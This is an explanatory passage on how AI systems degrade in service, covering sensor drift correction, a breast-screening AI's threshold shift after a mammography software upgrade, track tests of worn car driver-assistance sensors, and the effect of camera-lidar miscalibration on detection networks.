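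Schaller and colleagues report that software that automatically chooses and combines classifiers performed about 16% better than the other methods they compared. They assume that later drift continues a pattern already present in the early batches. That is reasonable for a film that slowly loses sensitivity, but less so for a sensor that is exposed to a new poison in its third year.

### Correcting the response curve and scheduling recalibration

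An electronic nose is hard to correct because 128 numbers can drift at once. With a sensor that measures a single quantity, engineers can correct the response curve directly. Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Those Who Drift Are Lost*, did this for sensors of oxygen dissolved in water. Apart from noise, the signal *x* depends on the oxygen level *y* in a straight line:

*x* = β₀ + β₁*y*

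β₀ is the baseline, which is the signal when there is no oxygen, and β₁ is the sensitivity, the extra signal for each unit of oxygen. Calibration means exposing the sensor to known oxygen levels and working out both values. In service, the software reverses the formula to get the oxygen level:

*y* = (*x* − β₀)/β₁

Suppose the baseline is 10 millivolts and the sensitivity is 2 millivolts per percentage point of saturation. Fully saturated water then gives 210 millivolts. If the sensitivity falls to 1.6, the same water gives 170 millivolts, and software that still uses the old values reports 80% saturation.

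Hurst and colleagues assume that β₀ and β₁ change smoothly. They fit a curve to the past calibrations of each using Gaussian process regression, which estimates the value at any time and the uncertainty of that estimate. Less certain calibrations have less influence on the curve. The software then uses the current estimates instead of keeping the last calibration's values until the next calibration.

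Hurst and colleagues tested four sensors for 17 days in a tank at constant temperature, alternately bubbling air and nitrogen through the water and using an optical sensor as the reference. All four generally lost sensitivity, but by very different amounts. The researchers then corrected the recordings using calibrations from both before and after each reading. Compared with using only the most recent calibration, this cut the mean squared error by about 90% for the sensor that drifted most and by about 23% for the others.

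A safety system has to act on the current reading, so it can use only past calibrations. When the researchers used only those, the error fell by about 30% for the worst sensor and hardly at all for the other three.

Hurst and colleagues also used the uncertainty to decide which sensors to recalibrate sooner. They calibrate every sensor at a minimum rate, then divide the remaining calibrations among the sensors in proportion to their uncertainty. For example, suppose a team can calibrate each of four sensors every 50 hours, or 0.08 calibrations an hour in total, and wants no sensor to go longer than 100 hours without one. The minimum is 0.01 an hour for each sensor, or 0.04 in total, which leaves 0.04 to divide. If one sensor accounts for half of the total uncertainty and the others for a sixth each, the team should calibrate the first about every 33 hours and the others every 60. The algorithm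 moves towards these intervals gradually.

In the tank, this schedule reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% on average with the same total number of calibrations. Most of the gain came from the worst sensor, while the stable ones lost very little accuracy. But when the team was calibrating every 10 hours, the adaptive schedule increased the error by at least 10%.

The test was small, with four sensors over 17 days, and the method relies heavily on the assumption that sensors change smoothly. If someone knocks or repairs a sensor between two calibrations, the calculated uncertainty doesn't rise, so the next calibration isn't scheduled any earlier. The method also needs a reference, which a second instrument can provide in a tank, but there is no equivalent instrument that gives the true answer for a breast X-ray.

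### A breast-screening AI after an equipment upgrade

In 2023, researchers in Aberdeen reported a test of Mia, a commercial AI from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on records from a regional screening programme in Scotland. They ran one fixed version of Mia on the X-rays of 55,916 women, taken between April 2016 and March 2019 on five machines of the same model. Mia did not affect the women's care. Kheiron provided the software and its thresholds, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper. Only the academic researchers had access to the women's outcomes.

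Mia gives each woman's X-rays a score between 0 and 1 and flags her for calling back if the score reaches a threshold. At the supplier's preset threshold of 0.1117, it flagged 47.7% of the women, while the screening programme had called back 5.0%.

That first result is a case of domain expansion. The supplier had trained and tested Mia on machines from several manufacturers, including an older model from the same maker, but had never evaluated it on this one. The supplier then used a sample of the local X-rays with known outcomes to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938.

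With this threshold, the share of women flagged jumped on four of the machines, each on a different date. The researchers used information stored with the images to trace each jump to an upgrade of the manufacturer's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The upgrade included several changes that may have altered the images.

| Range across months | Machine software 1.7 | Machine software 1.8 |
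|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by the AI | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| Women the first human reader would call back | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

A change in the population is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to happen at each machine when that machine was upgraded. The human reader's figures also show no such jump. The evidence about cause is therefore much stronger than in the usual year-to-year comparison.

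The upgrade had the same effect as response drift, but it happened in one step. It changed the machine's code and not Mia's, so "without any code change" is true only of the AI, not of the whole installation.

The supplier then calculated separate thresholds for the two versions of the machine software, 0.2712 and 0.4319. Too few cancers dated from after the upgrade to make the second threshold reliable, so the researchers had to provide 35 more cases. With these thresholds, Mia flagged 13.0% of the 45,444 women whose X-rays the supplier had not used to set them. It would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found among them. The first human reader caught 261 and would have called back 5.4% of the women.

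At the original threshold, Mia had flagged 298 of the 303 cancers. The higher thresholds removed about 16,000 flags, but 21 of those cancers were no longer flagged. Someone had to decide whether that trade-off was acceptable. It probably was, because few screening programmes could use an AI that flags half of all women.

### Why a fixed threshold is so sensitive

An AI of this kind can get worse at *discrimination*, which is ranking women with cancer above women without, or it can lose *calibration*, so that a given score no longer corresponds to the same level of risk. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC don't change, but every score now overstates the risk.

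A threshold depends on calibration, and a small shift usually affects many people. Fewer than 1% of the women in Scotland had a cancer that screening found. A threshold that flags only about a tenth of the rest must fall within the upper part of their scores, with many healthy women just below it.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the scores of healthy women and women with cancer follow bell curves of equal width, with the cancer curve centered far enough above the healthy one to give an AUC of 0.95. The threshold is initially set to flag 10% of healthy women. All the scores then shift together by 0.64 standard deviations, either up or down, while the threshold stays the same.

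| Shift in all scores | Healthy women flagged | Women with cancer flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 85% | 0.95 |
| Up | 26% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Down | 3% | 66% | 0.95 |

The upward shift roughly matches the jump in Scotland and creates a lot of extra work, which staff would soon notice. The downward shift is more dangerous, because the share of cancers missed rises from 15% to 34% while the workload falls. In both cases, moving the threshold by the same 0.64 standard deviations would restore the original performance.

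Mia's AUC in Scotland was 0.95 for X-rays from before and after the upgrade combined. Along with the success of the new thresholds, this suggests that the upgrade mainly affected the calibration of the scores. A modest loss of discrimination could still have gone unnoticed, because only 66 of the 450 cancers found at screening came from upgraded machines.

The electronic nose's classifier needed new decision boundaries, and therefore new labelled measurements. It chose among six gases using 128 numbers that had drifted in different ways, so adjusting a single threshold would not have fixed it.

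The difference also affects how quickly a hospital could detect a problem. If an AI normally flags 10% of women, it should flag about 10 in a group of 100, give or take 3. If it suddenly flags 30, staff can be confident that something has changed, even without knowing who has cancer. A loss of discrimination is much harder to detect, because only about one woman in 100 has cancer, and a cancer that both the AI and the readers miss may not be found until years later.

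### What later studies have confirmed

In contrast, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in an evaluation with ties to the supplier, concluded that Mia had potential as an independent reader across different screening programmes and X-ray machines. The two findings are compatible, because an AI can rank women well by likelihood of cancer on many machines and still need a different threshold on each.

More recent work supports the view that image settings matter and can affect humans and AI differently. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) tested 11 leading AI models from a public competition, and an ensemble of them, on 28,278 screening examinations from a single US health system. Seven settings and measurements, including machine version and X-ray exposure, were associated with differences of up to 10 percentage points in the share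 of cancers caught and up to 5 points in the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

At higher exposure, the ensemble wrongly flagged more healthy women, but there was no clear effect on radiologists. Stronger breast compression had the opposite pattern. So even if its radiologists have noticed no problem, a hospital can't assume that its AI is working properly. These findings are associations across many examinations, and settings such as exposure depend partly on the woman's body, so the findings are weaker evidence of cause than the staggered upgrades in Scotland.

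Live use has also shown the need for local thresholds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's mammography AI in the UK's National Health Service, began with 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services. The AI caught more cancers than the first human reader (54% against 44%, counting cancers that emerged over 39 months) and cleared almost as many healthy women. It then ran alongside normal care at 12 sites, on 9,266 cases, without affecting any decisions. This live test showed that the distribution had shifted and the threshold needed recalibrating.

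The developers therefore still had to make a new adjustment, despite a strong result on past data from five services. The shift could have come from the women screened as well as the machines, so the study is stronger evidence that thresholds need checking than that equipment was the cause. The study recommends adaptive calibration and continuous monitoring.

Suppliers also regularly update commercial mammography AI models, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. A threshold that suits one combination of AI version and machine software may not suit another, so a hospital would need to record both versions with every score.

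Software could easily automate part of the correction by resetting the threshold whenever the share of flagged women moved away from 10%. In the simplified calculation above, this would come close to undoing the shift without any information about cancers. But it would also hide a real rise in cancer among the women attending. It could even hide a fault that made the X-rays unreadable and the scores random, because the AI would still flag 10% of women.

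## Track tests of worn and badly repaired car sensors

A car's sensors wear over many years, and few researchers can keep its software unchanged for that long. Instead, they can damage a sensor on purpose and drive the same car with and without the damage. The software is the same in both cases, so any consistent difference in the car's behavior must come from the sensor.

A team at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested worn and badly repaired car sensors on a track for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, which published the results in December 2025 as *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*. The team did the study because cars now last a long time. Almost 93% of new car models in the US had at least one driver-assistance feature in 2019, and by 2021 the average car on American roads was 12.1 years old. The supplier Continental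 expects some of its long-range radars to last 10,000 hours or 10 years, so a car could easily last longer than its radar.

The team found little public research on what happens then. Fleck, May and colleagues (2021), in *Data driven degradation of automotive sensors and effect analysis*, had already called this a "validation gap". Manufacturers routinely check that a sensor is robust, but Fleck and colleagues argue that someone also needs to test how a degraded sensor affects the AI that processes its data.

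The Virginia Tech team first created artificial wear, then tested it on separate sensors mounted on a moving car, and finally applied it to production cars.

### Making artificial wear

The team first looked for real worn parts in junkyards and repair shops. They found a few, including a scratched bumper and a slightly misaligned radar with insects stuck to it, but not enough variety for a systematic test. So they spread materials on flat sheets of plastic or glass, which they could place in front of any sensor. They also checked that plain sheets had about the same effect on the sensors as real bumpers and windscreens.

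The researchers then placed a traffic cone, a speed sign, a sedan and a person at distances of up to 60 m, and recorded each sensor's output with and without each treatment. For lidar, they compared five measures, such as the average brightness of the returned points. They scaled the change in each measure to between 0 and 1 and averaged the five results into a score. The treatments they kept had fairly high scores and differed clearly from one another.

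These tests are a good way to find damaging kinds of wear, but they don't show how often cars develop them. The team made the first samples deliberately extreme and used them to set the range for the later light, medium and heavy versions. The road tar on the radar panels was roughly 3, 5 and 6 mm thick, while the bumpers they measured were about 3 mm thick. A failure behind heavy tar therefore doesn't predict how the radar on an ordinary ten-year-old car will perform.

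The person reflected so little of the lidar's light that the team used only cars as targets for the rest of the project. This made the later tests easier in one respect, since wear that leaves a car detectable could still hide a pedestrian.

### How each treatment affects the signal

Cameras and lidar both rely on light, so the team used the same five treatments for them. Sandblasting leaves tiny pits in clear acrylic, as years of grit do in a windscreen, and the rough surface scatters light. A green film absorbs red and blue light, much as discoloured plastic absorbs some colours more than others. Off-gassing film is the haze that forms on glass when nearby plastic gives off vapour.

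The other two treatments mainly bend light. Clear silicone sealant, which stood in for tree sap, has an uneven surface that curves at the edges and acts as a lens. It looked almost harmless to the naked eye but had a greater effect than the team expected. Shellac, a varnish, also hardens into an uneven coat and can trap air bubbles that distort the view further.

A car's radar usually sits behind the bumper or grille, so its signal passes through whatever is in front of it both on the way out and on the way back. A poor repair with body filler and aluminium mesh can weaken that signal. The talc in unpainted filler absorbs water, which weakens radar signals, and the mesh can act as an antenna and turn some of the radio energy into heat.

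Mesh also tends to block radio waves longer than its holes are wide. The holes here were 3 to 4 mm across. The wavelength is 3.9 mm for a 77 GHz radar and 12.5 mm for a 24 GHz radar, so the mesh affected the 24 GHz radars more in the stationary tests.

Steel-reinforced epoxy is a repair glue that contains metal, which reflects radio waves. The team also tested ordinary epoxy, road tar to imitate road grime, and spruce needles to imitate plant debris that collects in front of a radar. Drivers may not notice such a build-up because dirt on the inside of a bumper is hard to see. It is also hard to clean off.

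Even a clean aftermarket bumper, 0.1 to 0.2 mm thicker than the original, reduced the radar's signal-to-noise ratio by 1 decibel. The researchers suspect that the loss came from the extra thickness or from water absorbed by lower-quality plastic. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a loss of 1 decibel shortens the detection range by about 6% if nothing else changes. A loss of 12 decibels would halve the range.

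### Sensors on a moving car

For the second stage, the team mounted two cameras, four radars and four lidars on the roof of a 2010 Chevrolet Impala. They drove it near a second Impala, and each car carried a GPS accurate to about 10 cm. In some runs, the test car approached the second car from behind, driving 10 mph faster, and then dropped back. In others, it weaved towards the second car while that car was parked.

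After the heaviest sandblasting, the most expensive lidar received only 62 laser points from the other car at 13 m, down from 2,050. Light sandblasting reduced a cheaper lidar's count at 20 m from about 270 to 150.

The team analysed only one of the two cameras, a common automotive model that outputs detected objects rather than images. Most treatments did not change the maximum distance at which it detected the other car. But even the lightest coat of shellac stopped it from detecting the car at all in three of the four types of run.

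Filler with mesh and both kinds of epoxy significantly reduced the number of echoes that the 77 GHz radars received from within 45 m. In one weaving test, a medium layer of filler with mesh also cut about 12 decibels from the echo strength that a 24 GHz radar measured. If that loss applied generally, it would halve the radar's range. However, some of the weaving runs are weak evidence about damage, because the long-range 24 GHz radar could not keep track of the parked car even when nothing covered the radar.

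The analysis probably understated the problem. The researchers used the other car's GPS position to place a box 1.8 times the car's size around it, and counted every laser point and radar echo inside the box as coming from that car. A production car has to find the other vehicle without being given its position. The researchers acknowledge that this method could have masked some effects of the damage. They also kept the road almost empty, whereas a car in traffic has to separate many objects.

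Some results seemed to be the opposite of what one would expect. For a short-range 24 GHz radar, heavier layers of filler with mesh led to smaller position errors in one test, and the heaviest layer produced the most detections in another test. Several treatments also raised the average echo strength.

The researchers suggest that damage can filter out weak echoes and leave only the strongest, which come from the most prominent parts of the detected car. Suppose a car returns one echo with a strength of 10 and four with a strength of 1, for an average of 2.8, and the radar ignores anything below 0.8. If a layer of filler halves every echo, only the strongest stays above the limit, and the average rises to 5 even though the radar receives much less signal. The remaining echo may also give a steadier position than five echoes from different parts of the car.

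This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it directly. If it is right, average error is a poor measure of damage because it leaves out the objects the radar missed. A radar that detected only one car in ten but located it perfectly would have an average error of zero. The weak signals that disappear could also be the only ones from a pedestrian or motorcyclist.

On average, the treatments affected the strength of the radar echoes more than the accuracy of the measured positions. The researchers note that this could delay detection. A worn radar might therefore locate a stopped car accurately but too late.

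### Automatic braking with a degraded radar

In the third stage, the team tested three unnamed production cars. Each had a forward radar, a camera behind the windscreen, and software that combined their data. The team left lidar out of this stage because few production cars had it.

A driver approached a stationary soft dummy car at 25 mph, with a treated panel in front of the radar and nothing in front of the camera. The team recorded whether the collision warning and automatic emergency braking worked. With no panel, both functions worked in all three cars. The table shows the results for Vehicle 1.

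| Treatment in front of the radar | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxy | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Road tar | Worked | Failed | Failed |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | Failed | Failed | Not run |
| Filler with mesh | Worked | Worked | Failed |
| Spruce needles | Worked | Worked | Failed |

Vehicle 1 failed in 6 of the 14 conditions. Each time, both the warning and the braking failed, which suggests that the system had not detected the dummy car. Vehicles 2 and 3 did not fail in any of their 15 conditions.

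Vehicle 1 became less safe without any code change. It braked for the dummy car when its radar was uncovered, but not when the radar was behind 5 mm of tar.

Combining two sensors did not protect Vehicle 1, even though its camera was clear throughout. The researchers suggest that its software may have relied more heavily on accurate echo strength. Another possible reason is the rule for combining the sensors. A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle can lose one and still stop, but if both must agree, which helps prevent unnecessary braking, losing either one disables automatic braking. Engineers call both designs sensor fusion, so a buyer can't tell from the term alone whether the car can tolerate a worn sensor.

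Vehicles 2 and 3 may have passed because their radars still worked despite the damage or because their cameras compensated. If the cameras compensated, the result might not hold at night or in low sun. The team did not cover both sensors in any braking test, but an old car is likely to have a worn windscreen as well as a dirty bumper.

The low speed also made the test easier. The institute's safety committee recommended the lowest speed at which the function would activate, whereas NHTSA's standard warning test uses 45 mph. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car needs 44 m to stop from 45 mph but only 16 m from 25 mph. A radar that didn't detect the dummy until it was 30 m away would leave enough room to stop from 25 mph but not from 45 mph.

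The samples are also small. If every condition were equally hard and the team ran each one once, 15 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. Three cars can't represent the whole market, so finding one failure-prone car among them doesn't show how common such cars are.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, still worked in all three cars with every radar treatment the team tried. The road was straight and the car in front was moving. The researchers attribute the result to sensor fusion and to the longer time the system has to detect and track the other car, but they would need to test the camera and radar separately to confirm this.

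This could easily mislead the driver of Vehicle 1. The car might follow traffic smoothly every day even though its emergency braking could no longer detect a stopped car.

### How long a fault can go unreported

Losing emergency braking is less dangerous if the driver knows about it. To find out whether Vehicle 1 could diagnose the fault, the team put the heaviest steel-reinforced epoxy in front of its radar and repeated the braking test. After about three tests and 15 minutes, a service light came on. The dashboard also showed that cruise control was unavailable and that collision warning and emergency braking were off.

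Lighter layers of the same epoxy had already disabled the braking, so the car had probably been without it for the full 15 minutes. A car on a freeway at 65 mph would travel about 16 miles in that time.

Some delay is hard to avoid because a blocked radar and a clean radar on an empty road both receive few echoes. Engineers told the team that some radars estimate their typical detection range and use it to recognise a blockage. This presumably requires other objects to detect, so the delay might be shorter in traffic than on a test track.

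When the team removed the epoxy and restarted the car, all the functions came back. The team did not test whether a restart also clears the error while the damage is still there. If it does, someone who makes only ten-minute trips might never see the warning.

Vehicle 3 displayed system warnings during the braking tests, although it braked every time. Vehicle 2 never displayed one. Perhaps the damage was too slight to affect its radar, or perhaps its software could not detect the damage. The driver therefore couldn't infer much about the state of the radar from the absence of a warning.

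The same institute, VTTI, has developed an algorithm to detect degraded sensors in automated driving systems. The project used 100 events from recorded everyday driving to establish normal sensor performance, then tested the algorithm in simulation. Its examples of degradation include bad weather, cyberattacks and malfunctions, which are often more sudden than years of wear.

### Lane markings and a degraded camera

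For lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance, the team covered the camera instead of the radar. They tested Vehicles 1 and 3 at 35 mph on a straight track with a dashed yellow line on the left and a solid white line on the right. They filmed the road and the dashboard together to measure how much of the time the car displayed the correct markings and warnings.

Even with a clear camera, Vehicle 1 missed the left marking about 60% of the time, so its results for that side are almost useless for judging wear. The right side is more informative because the car detected that marking better when the camera was clear. Tint, sealant and shellac greatly reduced detection on both sides, while off-gassing film affected mainly the left.

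Vehicle 3 performed better overall. Its worst results came with heavy sandblasting and with light or medium shellac. Heavy shellac caused fewer errors than the lighter coats. Light and heavy sealant also caused errors, but medium sealant caused hardly any.

The researchers noticed fewer air bubbles in the heavy shellac, which may explain its better result. They had graded shellac by the number of coats, so "heavy" meant more varnish but not necessarily more distortion. Each condition was run only once, so some of these reversals could also be due to chance.

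When a light treatment stopped Vehicle 1 from detecting any markings, the team skipped the heavier versions. Vehicle 3's results show that a heavier version can be less harmful. The team acknowledges that it may therefore have missed similar reversals in Vehicle 1.

The lane tests also show how wear and road conditions can combine. Off-gassing film on the camera mainly impaired Vehicle 1's detection of the marking it already had trouble detecting. An owner who drives on roads with solid white lines might not notice the film until the car reaches a road with worn yellow dashes.

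### The manufacturers' position

In spring 2020, the team interviewed experts from four carmakers, four suppliers and an automotive services association. Several manufacturers said that these systems only assist drivers, who remain responsible for driving safely. They also said that the car would disable the system if a health check found that performance had degraded. Most of the organisations used sensor fusion for at least some features, partly so that one sensor could compensate for another. One instead designed each sensor to diagnose itself without relying on a second.

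The summary of *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* states that the limited vehicle tests "reinforced" the claim about disabling degraded systems, particularly for collision warning and emergency braking. That reading is generous, because Vehicle 1 turned these functions off and informed the driver only after about 15 minutes in the repeated test with thick epoxy. For most of that time, the driver would have had no reason to think that emergency braking was unavailable. Some of the experts had said that a system might keep running when the degradation was hard to measure.

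The argument about responsibility is stronger for cruise control than for emergency braking. A driver who is watching the road can take over if cruise control follows too closely. Emergency braking is mainly for moments when the driver has missed something, so an attentive driver is not a substitute for it. In fairness to the manufacturers, a car that has lost this function may be no more dangerous than an older car that never had it, provided its driver has not come to rely on it.

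The claim about fusion is plausible for Vehicles 2 and 3 but clearly wrong for Vehicle 1's emergency braking. A carmaker that relies on fusion in a safety argument therefore needs to test that particular car with each sensor degraded, and preferably with both degraded at once.

### Faults after a repair

A repair can restore a worn sensor or introduce a new fault. According to guidance from the American Automobile Association (AAA), a car may need its sensors recalibrated after a minor collision, a new windscreen, a suspension repair, a wheel alignment or a change of tyre size. The car may display no warning that the sensors need recalibrating.

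In a typical static recalibration, a technician finds the line along which the rear wheels push the car, then places targets at exact positions 3 to 6 m away. The tyres must be at the right pressure, the fuel tank full and the boot free of heavy items, since all of these affect the car's angle. Some sensors also need a drive of 5 to 30 minutes on a fairly straight road with clear markings. The interviews suggested that independent workshops had no standard procedure to follow, and that it was unclear whether workshops and owners understood how a new windscreen could affect these systems.

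To test the effect of a badly mounted camera, the team moved one from a sedan to another of similar size. The second car's windscreen tilted the camera by a few degrees, and the mounting height differed by a few centimetres. They weaved towards a parked car at 15 mph, once with the camera calibrated and once with it uncalibrated. The uncalibrated camera didn't detect the parked car until it was closer, and misplaced it by a few metres both along and across the road. The position error was greatest when the parked car was far away.

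A small tilt can cause a large error in estimated distance, because a single camera can judge distance from how far below the horizon a car's tyres appear. If a camera 1.3 m above the road is tilted half a degree out of alignment, a car 30 m away may appear to be 25 m away, and one 10 m away may appear to be 9.4 m away. If the tilt is in the opposite direction, the car at 30 m appears to be at 38 m, and the system might brake too late.

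The team compared two runs and did not repeat the test with the production cars. The comparison shows that a mounting error can produce wrong positions, but not whether a car would warn its driver or still brake in time. It also does not show how often workshops leave cameras with this error. Measuring that would require inspecting a representative sample of repaired cars and comparing each camera's actual angle with its stored calibration.

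The experts warned that when software fuses a misaligned camera's data with another sensor's, the camera's error can make the combined position wrong as well.

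## Injected calibration errors in recorded driving data

The effect of a small calibration error is hard to isolate in track drives because no two are quite identical. With recorded data, researchers can take a drive from a public dataset, alter the stored position or angle of one sensor, and run the same detection software on the same scenes with as many different errors as they like.

These tests change the stored calibration values while the camera stays in place, whereas calibration drift in a car moves the camera and leaves the stored values the same. For small errors, the effect on the software is almost the same, because in both cases the stored values no longer match the camera.

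### How software matches lidar points to pixels

A lidar measures distances, while a camera records colour and texture. To combine them, software has to work out which pixel shows the object that reflected each laser pulse. It starts by converting the point from the lidar's coordinates to the camera's:

*q* = *Rp* + *t*

Here *p* is the point's position relative to the lidar and *q* is its position relative to the camera. *R* is the rotation between the two sensors and *t* is the offset between them. Together, *R* and *t* are the extrinsic calibration. The software then finds the pixel column, *u*:

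*u* = *c* + *fx*/*z*

The point lies *x* metres to the side of the camera and *z* metres ahead of it. The focal length *f* and the central column *c* are part of the camera's intrinsic calibration.

If a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels has turned sideways by 0.5°, laser points near the middle of the image land about 10 pixels from where they should, whatever their distance. A pedestrian half a metre wide covers 60 pixels at 10 m but only 12 at 50 m, so at 50 m most of the laser points from the pedestrian land on the background. If the camera has instead shifted sideways by 5 cm, the error shrinks with distance, from 6 pixels at 10 m to about 1 pixel at 50 m.

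An error of 0.5° displaces an object by 0.44 m at a distance of 50 m and by 0.87 m at 100 m. An error of 2° displaces it by 1.75 m at 50 m.

If a camera's two mounting points are 10 cm apart, moving one of them by only 0.9 mm turns the camera by 0.5°. Cholakkal, Arrigoni and Braghin (2025), in *RLCNet*, name vibration, heat and minor collisions as causes of miscalibration. A parking knock could plausibly move a bracket by a millimetre. Heat alone is a less convincing explanation for a small metal mount. If a sensor stood on two aluminium supports, each 10 cm tall and 10 cm apart, even a 50°C difference between them would tilt it by less than 0.1°. Heat could matter more for plastic mounts, which expand several times as much, or between a windscreen camera and a roof lidar, which sit on different parts of the car's body.

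### Detection scores with a misaligned camera

*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) measured how calibration errors affect a network that detects objects using six cameras and a lidar. The study used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore in which people have marked the objects. The researchers added errors to the cameras' stored positions and angles but left the lidar's unchanged.

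The network places features from both types of sensor on a shared overhead map of the area around the car. Each cell is half a metre wide, so at 50 m a camera error of 0.5° moves the camera's features by almost one cell, and an error of 2° moves them by three and a half. An optional alignment module estimates the offset between the two sets of features and adjusts both to correct it.

*Mean average precision* (mAP) is one of two common scores in such tests. To calculate it, a program sorts the detections from most to least confident. Further down the list, recall (the share of real objects found) rises, while precision (the share of detections that are correct) usually falls. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions for ten classes, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic cones.

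The *nuScenes detection score* (NDS) also counts how accurately the network describes the objects it finds:

NDS = ½ × mAP + ½ × average of (1 − error)

The average covers errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes (such as whether a car is parked), each capped at 1. Papers usually multiply both scores by 100. The table shows the NDS for two versions of the network, with the share of the original score in brackets.

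| Error added to the cameras | Without alignment module | With alignment module |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| 0.5° and 5 cm | 70.8 (96.7%) | 73.4 (98.1%) |
| 1° and 10 cm | 67.9 (92.8%) | 71.6 (95.7%) |

The gap between the versions with and without the module widens from 1.6 points at zero error to 6.5 points at 2°. Narayanan and colleagues say that the module cuts the loss at 2° by 52%, which implies a loss of about 9.4 points without it and 4.5 with it.

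Without the module, the network keeps about 87% of its score at 2°. The complete network keeps 87.9% when all its cameras fail. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the network, but it suggests that a badly misaligned camera can be about as bad as no camera. A car that detected the error might do just as well by ignoring its cameras.

The loss at 0.5° is small partly because the scoring is lenient. Under nuScenes's rules, a detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the real object's centre, and mAP averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. A displacement of 0.44 m would be within all four limits. (Narayanan and colleagues describe a different rule, which requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap by half.) The loss is also small because the lidar still measures positions correctly.

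The scores cover objects up to 50 m away, much less than the 85 m a car needs to stop from 65 mph. They also combine near and far objects, although an angular error matters more for the far ones. Even with correct calibration, the complete network's mAP falls from 80 within 20 m to 56 beyond 30 m.

Some of the paper's figures also contradict each other. For the version without the module, the standard formula gives an NDS of at most about 68 from the listed mAP and errors, but the paper reports 73.2. The same formula reproduces the scores it lists for several competing networks. The percentages above are therefore better treated as rough indications.

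In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) used two other groups' benchmarks of detection with misaligned sensors to decide how much error is tolerable. They accept up to 0.3° and 2 cm, and treat 0.5° or 4 cm as a fault. These limits come from outside the paper and fit with a small but real loss at 0.5°. Narayanan and colleagues also compare their network with others on about 20 standard types of data corruption, but none is misalignment between camera and lidar, so the comparison can't show whether their network tolerates drift better than the others.

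Narayanan and colleagues call 0.5° a realistic amount of drift and cite a 2013 paper by Levinson and Thrun. Tahiraj and colleagues describe that paper as an early method for detecting misalignment, which is different from a survey of cars in service. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of temperature-induced calibration drift in automotive lidar and radar, which provide other evidence that drift occurs. But researchers choose the errors they inject, so a test with injected errors can't show how many cars have them.

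A lower mAP is also hard to translate into crashes, because the metric gives traffic cones the same weight as pedestrians and counts an object behind the car as much as one in its path. A network could lose 3% of its score by missing distant cones, which might never matter, or by missing pedestrians at crossings. A car also tracks objects over many frames, so it can often recover from a single missed detection. Drift is harder to recover from than random noise because it shifts every frame in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. To measure the effect on crashes, researchers would need to let the misaligned system control the brakes and steering, in simulation or on a track.

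### Detecting misalignment

Tahiraj and colleagues trained a network to detect only whether a camera and a lidar are aligned. It projects the lidar points onto the image using the stored calibration, then extracts features from the image and from the projected points. Training made the two sets of features similar at each location when the sensors are aligned and different when they aren't. A classifier then gives a yes-or-no answer.

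They tested it on 4,541 frames from KITTI, another public driving dataset. With injected errors of 0.5–1° and 10–20 cm, its accuracy was 99.08%. It raised no false alarms and missed 1.8% of the misaligned frames.

The test was easier than detecting real drift because it left out rotation errors between 0.1° and 0.5°, which a slowly drifting camera has to pass through. The "aligned" frames had errors of at most 0.1° and 5 mm. Leaving a gap does make sense in training, because almost identical examples with opposite labels would make learning harder.

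Zero false alarms is also a weaker result than it seems. Even if all 4,541 frames were aligned examples, the rule of three would allow up to one false alarm in every 1,500 frames, or about 24 an hour at ten frames a second. A carmaker could require several alarms in a row, which would also give the network more chances to detect an error it had missed. This works well if the mistakes are independent, but they could easily cluster on an empty road, where the sensors have little to compare.

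The network was less accurate when the researchers changed the camera's intrinsic values instead. With changes of 3–5%, it missed 12% of the faulty frames, which is still a good result for a network trained only on extrinsic errors. But Tahiraj and colleagues warn that a downstream program may treat a wrong focal length as a turned camera and "correct" an angle that was right.

### Correcting the calibration while driving

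Cholakkal and colleagues go further and estimate the error itself, for a camera, lidar and radar together. Their system, RLCNet, runs five networks in sequence, and each corrects the data before the next one processes it. The first network handles errors of up to 10° and 50 cm, and the last up to 1° and 5 cm.

RLCNet also adjusts its three estimates of the sensors' relative positions until they agree. It can do this because the lidar's position relative to the camera and the camera's position relative to the radar together determine the lidar's position relative to the radar. The estimates can agree and still be wrong, for example if the camera's estimated angle is off by the same amount relative to both other sensors.

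After RLCNet's correction, the mean calibration error between lidar and camera was 0.22° and 0.93 cm on 2,247 test frames recorded in Delft. The angular error alone displaces an object 50 m away by 19 cm. In operation, RLCNet rejects outliers and takes a moving average of its estimates, giving more weight to recent ones. Averaging reduces random errors but not a consistent bias, and averaging over more estimates slows the response when something knocks the camera.

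Radar is harder to align with a camera because it produces few points and measures height poorly. *RC-AutoCalib* (Luu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested a correction network on 1,623 samples from nuScenes, with injected errors of up to 10° and 25 cm on each axis. The network left a mean error of 0.43° per axis, but 0.95° for yaw, which normally means the left–right angle. A yaw error of that size shifts an object 50 m away by 0.83 m.

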